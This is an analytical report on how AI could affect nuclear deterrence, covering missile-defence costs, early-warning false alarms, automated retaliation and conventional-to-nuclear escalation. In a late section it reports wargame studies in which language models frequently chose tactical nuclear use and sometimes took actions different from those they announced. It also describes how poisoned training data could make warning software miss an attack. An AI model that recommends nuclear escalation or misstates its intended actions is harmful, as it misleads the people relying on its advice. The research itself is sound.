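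*Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike* (Moric and Kadyshev, 2025) estimates how much the United States would have to spend, relative to its opponent, on a defence that stops 90 per cent of an attack by land-based missiles. It would have to spend about eight times as much if each interceptor worked 90 per cent of the time and no decoys were mistaken for warheads, and about 70 times as much if interceptors worked half the time and decoys could not be identified. Moric gives the prices behind these results: about $42 million for a missile and its silo, $487 million for a new ground-based interceptor and $60 million for a ship-based one. The ratios exclude the costs of developing the system and of its external sensors.

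Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, argues against rejecting a missile defence on this ratio alone, partly because the opponent may not know the true ratio. The United States could also afford a very poor ratio against North Korea, whose economy is tiny by comparison. But Russia and China can afford many more missiles, and they do not need to know the exact ratio to see that building more would help.

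A successful first strike improves the cost ratio for the side with the interceptors. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of the opponent's launchers, the opponent has to build 20 missiles for each one that survives. The ratio then falls from 70 to 3.5, not counting the cost of the strike.

### Pimpale's argument

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a state with a large lead in AI could reverse the ratio. He expects AI to be able to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A state that achieved this first could afford several enormous projects at once, each meeting a different requirement for a disarming strike.

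| Requirement | How AI would help, according to Pimpale | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Faster, more precise missiles, and cyber attacks that confuse or delay warning | The victim might still launch in time |
| Destroy every missile submarine | Radar and laser satellites find them, and underwater drones follow them | Cheaper equipment does not make seawater easier to see through |
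| Destroy every mobile launcher | The same radar satellites track them | Tunnels, disguises and decoys |
| Destroy every silo | More accurate missiles | The victim may already have fired |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Decoys, faster missiles and attacks on the satellites |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Accurate, low-yield warheads kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions | Leaders may still refuse, and some targets need large warheads |

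Pimpale supports his cost forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this is office work that AI might do. The other 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing and launching the hardware.

If AI made all the office work free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by about two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale replies that production costs include a lot of hidden engineering. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, which the manufacturer has to recover from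 few sales. This argument holds for small orders, but a programme that bought tens of thousands of satellites would already spread these costs thinly, with or without AI.

The next table shows how cheaper interceptors would change Moric and Kadyshev's ratios if the opponent's costs stayed the same. A ratio below one means the side with the interceptors spends less than its opponent.

| Situation | Best case for interceptors | Less reliable interceptors, confused by decoys |
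|---|---|---|
| Today's costs | 8 | 70 |
| Costs fall to a third | 2.7 | 23 |
| Costs fall to a tenth | 0.8 | 7 |
| Today's costs, after a strike that destroys 95 per cent | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Costs fall to a third, after the same strike | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| Costs fall to a tenth, after the same strike | 0.04 | 0.35 |

A tenfold saving would reverse the ratio only in the best case. Destroying 95 per cent of the launchers first would improve the ratio twice as much, and doing both would reverse it even with less reliable interceptors. Pimpale's argument therefore depends more on finding submarines and mobile launchers than on making interceptors cheap, and cheaper equipment helps less with the search.

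### What AI might not make cheap

AI has advanced very quickly in software and mathematics, and it may well shorten the design of a new interceptor from years to months. Testing is harder to speed up because engineers still have to launch interceptors at real targets. American tests have not included jamming, evasive targets, or missiles with several warheads.

Factories and rockets also impose limits, because skilled workers still do the welding, assembly and launch work, and new plants take time to build. Pimpale's forecast does not require progress in robotics, but a tenfold saving would be much more plausible if robots could do this work.

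His argument also assumes that the rival doesn't cut its costs as much. If both sides' costs fell tenfold, the ratio would return to 70. Similar predictions date back at least to the Reagan years, when the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that cheaper computers, sensors and launches were shifting the cost ratio in favour of defence. All three did become much cheaper, yet Moric and Kadyshev's estimates still strongly favour the side with the missiles.

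### Interceptors in orbit

A long-range missile is easiest to stop during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when its engines are burning brightly and it has not yet released warheads or decoys. Ships and ground bases are too far away to reach missiles rising from deep inside Russia or China, so interceptors would have to be in orbit. But most interceptors in low orbits would be too far from the missile when it took off.

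Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calculated how many satellites would be needed to keep one interceptor within reach of each missile. Their model works out at roughly:

N = M × A / (πr²)

N is the number of satellites and M is the number of missiles that take off together. A is the area of the Earth's surface between the northern and southern limits of the satellites' coverage. The distance r is the interceptor's speed multiplied by the time it has to reach the missile, plus the radius of the launch area.

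For example, a Chinese missile might burn for 190 seconds. If the defender took 30 seconds to detect it and release an interceptor travelling at four kilometres a second, the interceptor could cover 640 kilometres before the missile's engines stopped. The defender would then need about 248 satellites for each missile. The table gives results for three targets, using the same speed and response time.

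| Target | Time missile burns | Satellites | Initial cost | Replacement cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean mobile missiles | 100 seconds (hypothetical) | 5,646 | $24 billion | $5 billion |
| 110 Chinese missiles in one silo field | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| 34 heavy Russian missiles in silos | 245 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2 billion |

The Russian figure is low partly because it allows interception up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when most of the warheads would already have separated. Faster interceptors would not necessarily save money. With interceptors capable of eight kilometres a second, defending against missiles from the Chinese silo field would require only 7,094 satellites, but each would weigh 5.4 tonnes instead of 0.7, and the initial cost would rise to $171 billion.

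These costs assume that each interceptor costs only $1.3 million before launch, which Lair and colleagues call a best case. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a national missile defence would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the CBO's design has 7,800 satellites at $22 million each and could engage only ten missiles at once. At $22 million each, the satellites for the Chinese silo field would cost about $600 billion.

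The satellites for that field would weigh about 19,500 tonnes, enough to fill more than 1,100 of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rockets. Air resistance would bring them down after about five years, so replacing them would take more than 220 launches every year. Lair and colleagues estimate that launches account for about 70 per cent of the initial cost, so most of that cost would remain even if the interceptors were free. The CBO assumes cheaper rockets and much more expensive satellites, so launches make up less than 5 per cent of the total cost of its space interceptors. If the CBO is right, AI-led design would save far more than it would under Lair and colleagues' estimate.

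A first strike would reduce the number of satellites required. If it destroyed 95 per cent of the Chinese silo field, about 1,400 satellites could cover the remaining missiles. A constellation that China could easily overwhelm in peacetime might therefore look very threatening to Chinese planners who feared a first strike.

Lair and colleagues think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. A missile that burns for 100 seconds might weigh only 5 per cent more than a slower-burning one. In their model, fitting the Chinese silo field with such missiles would raise the number of satellites needed from about 27,000 to about 130,000. Russia or China could also give each warhead its own small engine, so that one interceptor could not destroy them all, or attack the satellites with lasers and missiles. A 1990 American study estimated that small anti-satellite missiles had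 a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended interceptors.

The defender could respond by automating its decisions. Cutting the response time to 15 seconds would reduce the number of satellites needed but leave people almost no time to decide. Lair and colleagues warn that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

### Where Golden Dome stands

Golden Dome is President Trump's plan to defend the United States against missiles from any opponent, including Russia and China. Its first stage has narrower aims. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a September speech by General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme. He said the first stage would connect existing systems to protect against attacks by states such as North Korea and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage would add newer technologies,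 such as directed energy weapons.

In November 2026 the Pentagon still expected an initial Golden Dome capability by the summer of 2028 and the finished system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027. No constellation of these interceptors exists yet, and one may never be built. Guetlein told Congress that he would not put boost-phase interceptors into production if they proved unaffordable (Defense One, 2026).

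Guetlein puts the cost of the programme at $185 billion, far below the CBO's estimate, but the Pentagon has not published a design that outsiders could check. Funding is also uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but most of the $17.5 billion requested for 2027 depends on a separate budget bill, and the Senate majority leader thinks that bill is unlikely to provide the money. Senate appropriators have proposed adding $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget instead.

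### The case that deterrence will survive

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI probably will not end mutual deterrence. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they gave reasons for each part of a nuclear force:

- Submarines are hard to follow even with many kinds of sensor, and rivals can sabotage sensors in contested waters. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find them all.
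- Mobile launchers have cheap ways to escape, such as netting, decoys and faster driving. In a crisis, their government could attack the satellites searching for them.
- Missile defences take years to build, and rivals could alter their own missile tests to mislead the AI that learns from them. They could also bypass the defences with underwater drones or bombs smuggled in beforehand.
- Command systems have many backups, including bunkers about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the largest uncertainty, but thinks governments will also use AI to defend their networks.

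Silos are the easiest part of a nuclear force to destroy, but an attacker who destroyed every silo would still have to deal with the rest.

Their most persuasive argument is that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance. A president might hear that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, but could not check this without risking the war the strike was meant to win. Better technology would not remove the problem, because the president would still have to be sure that the system had identified every disguised weapon.

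Winter-Levy acknowledges that some strategists would settle for less than complete success. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A government that expected a nuclear attack anyway might accept the result in the earlier table, where four missiles get through.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect rivals to notice a build-up and respond. This argument is strong for Pimpale's largest projects, because nobody could hide thousands of interceptors in orbit. It is weaker for software, because if AI suddenly became much better at analysing data that the United States already collects, Russia or China might not know until it was too late. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could create dangerous periods in which one side had improved and the other had not yet adapted. Even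 then, they expect testing, military bureaucracy and leaders' caution to slow the use of any new advantage.

### Racing against a system nobody has built

Because submarines and silos last for decades, governments have to plan for threats that do not exist yet. Suppose a planner wants ten missiles to reach their targets. If 41 per cent of launchers would survive an attack and the opponent has no missile defence, the planner needs about 24 launchers. If the planner expects a defence that stops three quarters of the surviving missiles, the number rises to 98. If the planner also expects only 5 per cent of launchers to survive, it rises to 800.

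None of this requires the opponent's missile defence to work, or even to exist. The CBO thinks Russia and China could use their existing missiles to overwhelm the defence it studied, but that they might still build more to make sure they keep that ability.

Pimpale expects governments that worry their deterrent is vulnerable to put forces on higher alert, rely more on launch on warning and threaten each other's satellites. They might also try to sabotage a rival's AI projects or cut off its supply of chips. Winter-Levy adds that some protective measures, such as driving launchers faster or letting lower-ranking officers order a launch, would make accidents more likely.

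A treaty could limit interceptors, surveillance satellites or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the state in the lead would agree, since only its rival would benefit. That objection is weaker while neither side can be sure who will be ahead in the 2030s, so an agreement may be easier to reach before the technology matures.

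## Early warning and the decision to launch

A government that fears a disarming strike may adopt launch on warning, a policy of retaliating after sensors indicate incoming missiles but before any land. Its leaders would then have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. AI could reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. It could also make a false alarm more convincing, because several sources that seem independent may depend on the same faulty software.

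### From sensor to leader

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has risen above their horizon. Computers combine these reports through data fusion, so that officers see a single track for each missile. The officers judge whether the attack is real, and commanders brief the leader, who decides whether to launch. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that American early warning is already semi-automated and that AI could improve how it processes, verifies and presents information.

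| Stage | How software could help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Separates a launch from background heat | Mistakes sunlight or a space launch for an attack |
| Data fusion | Matches satellite and radar reports in seconds | Copies one fault to every screen |
| Assessment | Compares the warning with intelligence on the rival's plans | Includes biased or fabricated intelligence |
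| Advice | Sets out options quickly | Omits a cautious option or favours a drastic one |
| Order | Finds a working route through a damaged network | Hackers block or forge messages |

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need five minutes to confirm the warning, and forces need ten minutes to carry out a launch order. The leader then has 15 minutes to decide. If a submarine fired the missile from close range and it arrived in 14 minutes, the leader would have no time to decide. Software that cut confirmation to one minute would give the leader 19 minutes in the first case and three in the second, though three minutes is very little time to question the software's assessment.

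Most nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but a human decision can still rest on automated advice. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the areas where AI is entering nuclear work. It argues that human control may mean little if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have no time to check them.

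### False alarms in the Cold War

In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American warning system and looked like a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. Officers rejected them after checking the satellites and radars directly and finding no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that another officer might have trusted the system.

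### What an alarm means

Suppose the chance that an attack begins on a given day is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. In a million days there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

The general formula is:

P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

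P is the chance that an alarm is real. On any given day, p is the chance of an attack, d is the chance that the sensor detects an attack if there is one, and f is the chance of an alarm if there is no attack.

With a second sensor whose errors are independent of the first's, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. The table shows what happens if some false alarms come from a fault in software that both sensors use.

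| Evidence | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 1% |
| One gives an alarm, and an independent sensor does not | 0.01% |
| Both give an alarm, with no shared faults | 99% |
| Both give an alarm, and 1 in 100 false alarms comes from a shared fault | 49% |
| Both give an alarm, and 1 in 10 false alarms comes from a shared fault | 9% |
| Both give an alarm, and all false alarms come from a shared fault | 1% |

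Even a rare fault shared by two sensors makes their agreement much weaker evidence of an attack. If the fault causes only one in 100 of each sensor's false alarms, two matching alarms are about as likely to be false as true, and an officer could not tell which from the screen.

Combining data helps most when the sources have no common cause of failure. An infrared satellite and a radar work on different physical principles, which helps, but they also need separate software and communications. Two AI programs from different companies might still make the same mistake if the companies trained them on the same simulated attacks. Losing a radar, as Russia did for a time after Ukraine's attack at Armavir, can leave officers unable to confirm or dismiss a satellite's alarm.

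The chance of an attack also rises in a crisis. If it were one in 1,000 on a given day, an alarm from a single sensor would be real about 91 per cent of the time. Leaders who wrongly believed they were in such a crisis would therefore think an alarm had a 91 per cent chance of being real when the actual chance was 1 per cent.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for assessing the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

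Even if two alarms are 99 per cent likely to be real, a leader who always launched in response would start a nuclear war by mistake in one case out of 100. Leaders can avoid this risk by waiting if their forces would survive an attack. In the earlier example, where 41 of 100 mobile launchers survived, a leader could wait for the first explosion and still retaliate. If only five would survive, waiting would seem much more dangerous. Better counterforce weapons can therefore make false alarms more dangerous even if the warning system has not changed.

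### The case for automation

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it could sort through far more data in a few minutes than people can, reducing both false alarms and missed attacks. It could also search a country's own command network for weaknesses before an opponent finds them. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that better data processing would matter less against a rival with few missiles, because there would be less data to process.

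In the example above, making false alarms ten times rarer would raise the chance that a single alarm is real from 1 to only 9 per cent. Adding an independent sensor would raise it to 99 per cent. AI might therefore help most by making a new kind of evidence usable, such as signals too faint or too numerous for people to analyse.

Some supporters would use AI for much more than early warning. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker argued that AI was suitable for all of nuclear command and control except the authority to release nuclear weapons without human supervision.

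A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggested that AI in nuclear command and control could be destabilising early on, before people understood how to use it. Experience could plausibly reduce this danger for tools that staff use every day, such as software for checking networks. It offers less reassurance about attack warning, because staff have no real attacks to learn from and a single mistake could be catastrophic.

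The American military does not seem to be in a hurry to use AI in this area. In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in War on the Rocks that such use was still at an early stage. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they judged that nuclear applications were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, but the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI to support planning and intelligence analysis for operations in Iran.

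This reassessment is compatible with NTI's warning that AI is already entering nuclear work. Software bought for conventional intelligence could also help analysts judge whether a rival is preparing a nuclear attack. A government might therefore come to depend on AI in a nuclear crisis without ever installing it in a launch system.

### Scarce data and automation bias

No early-warning system has ever detected a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train their software on missile tests, space launches and simulations. These may look quite different from hundreds of missiles launched at once. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day so far, so a record of accuracy does not show that a system could detect a real attack.

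Testing is also difficult. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system gives a false alarm no more than once in 10,000 days, developers would need to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could replay old sensor data to speed this up, but the recordings would not include conditions that had never occurred. Each software update could introduce faults.

Machine learning makes errors harder to diagnose because even the developers may not know why the software raised an alarm. Engineers can trace an alarm from older, rule-based software to the rule that produced it.

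Human review of an alarm helps only if the reviewer can disagree with the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much and stop questioning its conclusions, can undermine this check. Suppose 1 per cent of alarms are real, and an officer recognises nine out of ten false alarms and passes on nearly every real one. About 9 per cent of the alarms that reached the leader would then be real. If the officer approved every alarm, the figure would stay at 1 per cent, but the leader might believe that a person and a machine had independently reached the same conclusion.

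Schwartz and Horowitz use failures outside the nuclear field to show how quickly automation can go wrong. An automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, acting on readings from a single sensor, contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off share prices within minutes. Although the stock market recovered, a nuclear strike could not be reversed.

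### Hacking, poisoned data and fabricated media

A hacker who got into a warning system could create a false alarm or hide a real attack. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not make it completely safe. The Stuxnet attack, for example, damaged Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, whose systems were not connected to the internet.

Hackers may also try to stop a victim from retaliating. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues put military officers, officials and academics in a crisis. Many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Players do not risk their own cities, so these figures are poor forecasts, but they suggest that some leaders might see a cyber advantage as a chance to strike first.

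*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) is about catalytic war, in which a third party sets off a nuclear war between two other states. A terrorist group or a smaller state could attempt this without nuclear weapons of its own.

Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which software learns. An intruder could relabel recordings in a training database so that a program learned to ignore a certain type of missile. A rival might achieve something similar without breaking in, by putting an unusual pattern into all its missile tests. The software might come to depend on that pattern and miss an attack that lacked it. Poisoning is hard to notice because the software would work normally until it processed the case the attacker had chosen.

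Fabricated media would probably affect leaders' judgment without touching the sensors. For example, a fake video might show a rival's president announcing an attack. If it convinced leaders that the chance of an attack that day was one in a thousand instead of one in a million, they would have far more confidence in a false alarm, as in the calculation above. Experts could probably expose the video eventually, but perhaps not within 15 minutes. A fake video followed by a hacked sensor would be more dangerous than either alone, because leaders would think each confirmed the other.

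### Language models in simulated crises

Officers under pressure may also ask a language model to summarise events or compare options. Researchers have begun to test how these models behave in nuclear crises, though neither study below supports letting the models make nuclear decisions.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 329 turns across 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side could see the other's choice before making its own.

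At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, in 95 per cent of the games. Threats mostly failed to make opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
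|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because an accident made its action more severe than it had chosen. Under the rules, nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of such an accident. Gemini chose all-out war once.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never beat another model. When it faced a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of the time. The scenarios also differed, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. But a decision to launch on warning always has a deadline, and a model that seemed cautious in a test without one might behave very differently in a real crisis.

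The rules of the game partly explain the high rate of nuclear use. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A real leader who gained territory this way might lose several cities in return.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions about real states. Their August 2026 study has 151 scenarios written by experts, of which 76 concern escalation. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues varied the country and wording, and asked eight models each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios. For escalation, they found that:

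- Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent.
- The average rate for threats and use together was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States.
- Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by up to eight percentage points.
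- All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

Nuclear use was far more common in Payne's games, partly because each game involved many decisions. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. Repetition could explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it. The rest may come from the rules, the scenarios and the choice of models.

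Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, so neither can show whether AI advice would make nuclear war more likely. In an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models may behave differently from those in any of these studies.

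The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found should worry any military that uses such models for advice. An officer who asked only once might report a recommendation that the model would have contradicted if asked again. Asking five times would often reveal the inconsistency, but five matching answers from one model are not independent evidence. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

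### Dead Hand and automated retaliation

The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked once someone had activated it:

1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership was active.
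3. If the link was inactive, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

A person therefore still made the final decision. The system may remain active in Russia in some form.

Dead Hand could have made launch on warning less tempting. Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether an alarm was real, knowing that their forces could retaliate even if they died. The system also required an actual explosion, which is stronger evidence of an attack than a report of approaching missiles. Its check for lost contact with the leadership was less reliable, because a cyber attack or technical failure could also cut communications. If a nuclear accident happened at the same time, the official in the bunker might wrongly conclude that the country's leaders were dead.

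In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because new weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave little time to respond. American missile submarines would probably survive a first strike, so the argument depends mainly on whether leaders and their communications would survive. More backup communications could help with that problem without giving a computer the authority to launch.

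### Automation as a threat

A state could also use automation to support aggression. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a leader could make a nuclear threat more believable by letting a computer decide whether to launch. In *Delegating Destruction*, they compare nuclear confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An opponent may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war and invite retaliation, but a computer would not hesitate unless programmed to.

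Schwartz and Horowitz tested this argument on 800 British citizens in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of parliament later that year. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

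In the first study, participants put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated, and the share who strongly opposed defying Russia rose from 11 to 20 per cent. The second study left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

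The members of parliament were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying an automated threat. Yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

These effects are modest, and most participants did not change their minds. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, but a real state would be very unlikely to reveal the software that could prove its claim, and it would have a reason to bluff. People may also answer a survey differently from how they would decide in a war. The experiments are reasonable evidence that automation could make a threat somewhat more effective, but not that it would win a confrontation.

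Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. A government would be most tempted to do so if it were losing a conventional war or feared an attack on its leaders. North Korea's 2022 law, which threatens an automatic nuclear response to an attack on its leaders, shows that automation already appeals to at least one government. The law does not prove that a computer can launch North Korea's missiles.

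The risk of an accidental launch would grow the longer the system stayed on. If a state connected its missiles to the single sensor from the earlier example, which gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 0.3 per cent in a 30-day crisis and 3.6 per cent in a year. If two rivals both did this for a year, the chance that at least one of them launched by mistake would be about 7 per cent. A desperate leader might accept the risk for a month, but could then find it hard to switch the system off without appearing to back down.

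## How a conventional war could turn nuclear

A war fought with drones and non-nuclear missiles could lead to nuclear use that neither government had planned. This would most plausibly start with an attack on satellites, radars or communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, because the victim may think a nuclear strike will follow. A few roughly similar attacks have happened, and none has led to nuclear use. Drones can also make a crisis safer, because governments seem to retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost pilot.

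*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) distinguishes three types of escalation. Deliberate escalation occurs when a government knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a government acts intentionally but does not realise that its opponent will see the action as a major step. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction or a mistake, such as hitting the wrong target. Threats can deter only deliberate escalation, because in the other two cases nobody has decided to escalate.

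### Attacks on shared satellites, radars and communications

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) explains how entanglement could cause inadvertent escalation. Acton calls strikes "incidental attacks" if they aim to weaken an opponent's conventional forces but also damage its nuclear command and control. He thinks they are becoming more likely because non-nuclear weapons are improving and armed forces increasingly use the same systems for nuclear and conventional operations. China, Russia and the United States also plan to attack such systems in a conventional war. Since the Cold War, the United States has kept fewer backups to save money, so each loss would matter more.

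Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, describe three ways that such an attack could lead to nuclear use:

- **Crisis instability.** Russia or China loses radars or communications and fears that the United States is about to destroy its nuclear forces. It disperses its missiles or makes nuclear threats, and American leaders mistake these precautions for preparations to attack.
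- **Misinterpreted warning.** China attacks American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional missile defences. American leaders think China is trying to disable the defences of the United States itself before a nuclear strike.
- **The damage-limitation window.** American leaders don't expect a nuclear attack, but know that they would need these satellites and communications to find mobile missiles if one came. As they lose them, they may feel that they have to act soon or not at all.

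Reassurance might prevent the first two, but it would help much less with the third, because American leaders could understand China's intentions perfectly and still worry about losing their satellites.

The danger of misinterpretation depends partly on whether the victim can think of another reason for the attack. Suppose that leaders in a conventional war put the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at one in 1,000, and that an opponent preparing such a strike would attack a particular warning radar 90 per cent of the time. The table shows what the leaders should conclude if the opponent attacks that radar.

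| Chance that an opponent with only conventional aims would attack the radar | Chance that a nuclear strike is coming |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 47% |

An attack on a radar is weak evidence of a coming nuclear strike if the radar plays an obvious part in the conventional war, but much more alarming if it plays no part. Ukraine's attempt to hit the distant Orsk radar in 2024 was closer to the alarming case, though Russia had less to fear because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

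Sceptics can point out that no incidental attack has ever led to nuclear use, and that a government with survivable forces can wait for better evidence. The second point is strong for the United States but weaker for a country that plans to launch on warning. Acton notes that China seems to be considering such a policy, perhaps one that would apply only during crises. If China adopted it, losing its warning satellites could make its leaders fear losing their missiles too.

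Many Chinese and Russian experts doubt that inadvertent escalation is a serious risk. Acton and colleagues argue that this doubt makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who expect escalation to be deliberate will take fewer precautions in peacetime and assume the worst in a war. The Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov also say, in *Entanglement*, an extract published by Russia Matters, that politicians and military experts underestimate the danger that even a local conventional war could escalate unintentionally.

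### How drones and automated targeting add targets

A new conventional weapon can give a country a reason to attack its opponent's nuclear warning system, if the opponent would use that system to detect the weapon. Acton gives the example of boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide to their targets at hypersonic speed. Ballistic missile warning radars would mostly fail to detect them, so Russia would depend on early-warning satellites to see the launch. If the United States used non-nuclear boost-glide weapons, it would have a new reason to attack those satellites.

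Long-range drones could also help turn a conventional war nuclear. Many rely on satellites for navigation and communication, and an opponent that cannot shoot down enough drones may attack the satellites or their ground stations instead. Some of those satellites and stations might also carry nuclear orders. Drones also let a country attack radars and command posts it could not reach before, as Ukraine has done in Russia.

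A navy searching for attack submarines may look exactly as if it is searching for missile submarines, and the same search could find both. Acton and colleagues expect navies to take more risks with underwater drones because no crew would be in danger. The other side might then see a drone following its missile submarine and conclude that a disarming strike was coming, even if the drone's operators thought they had found an attack submarine.

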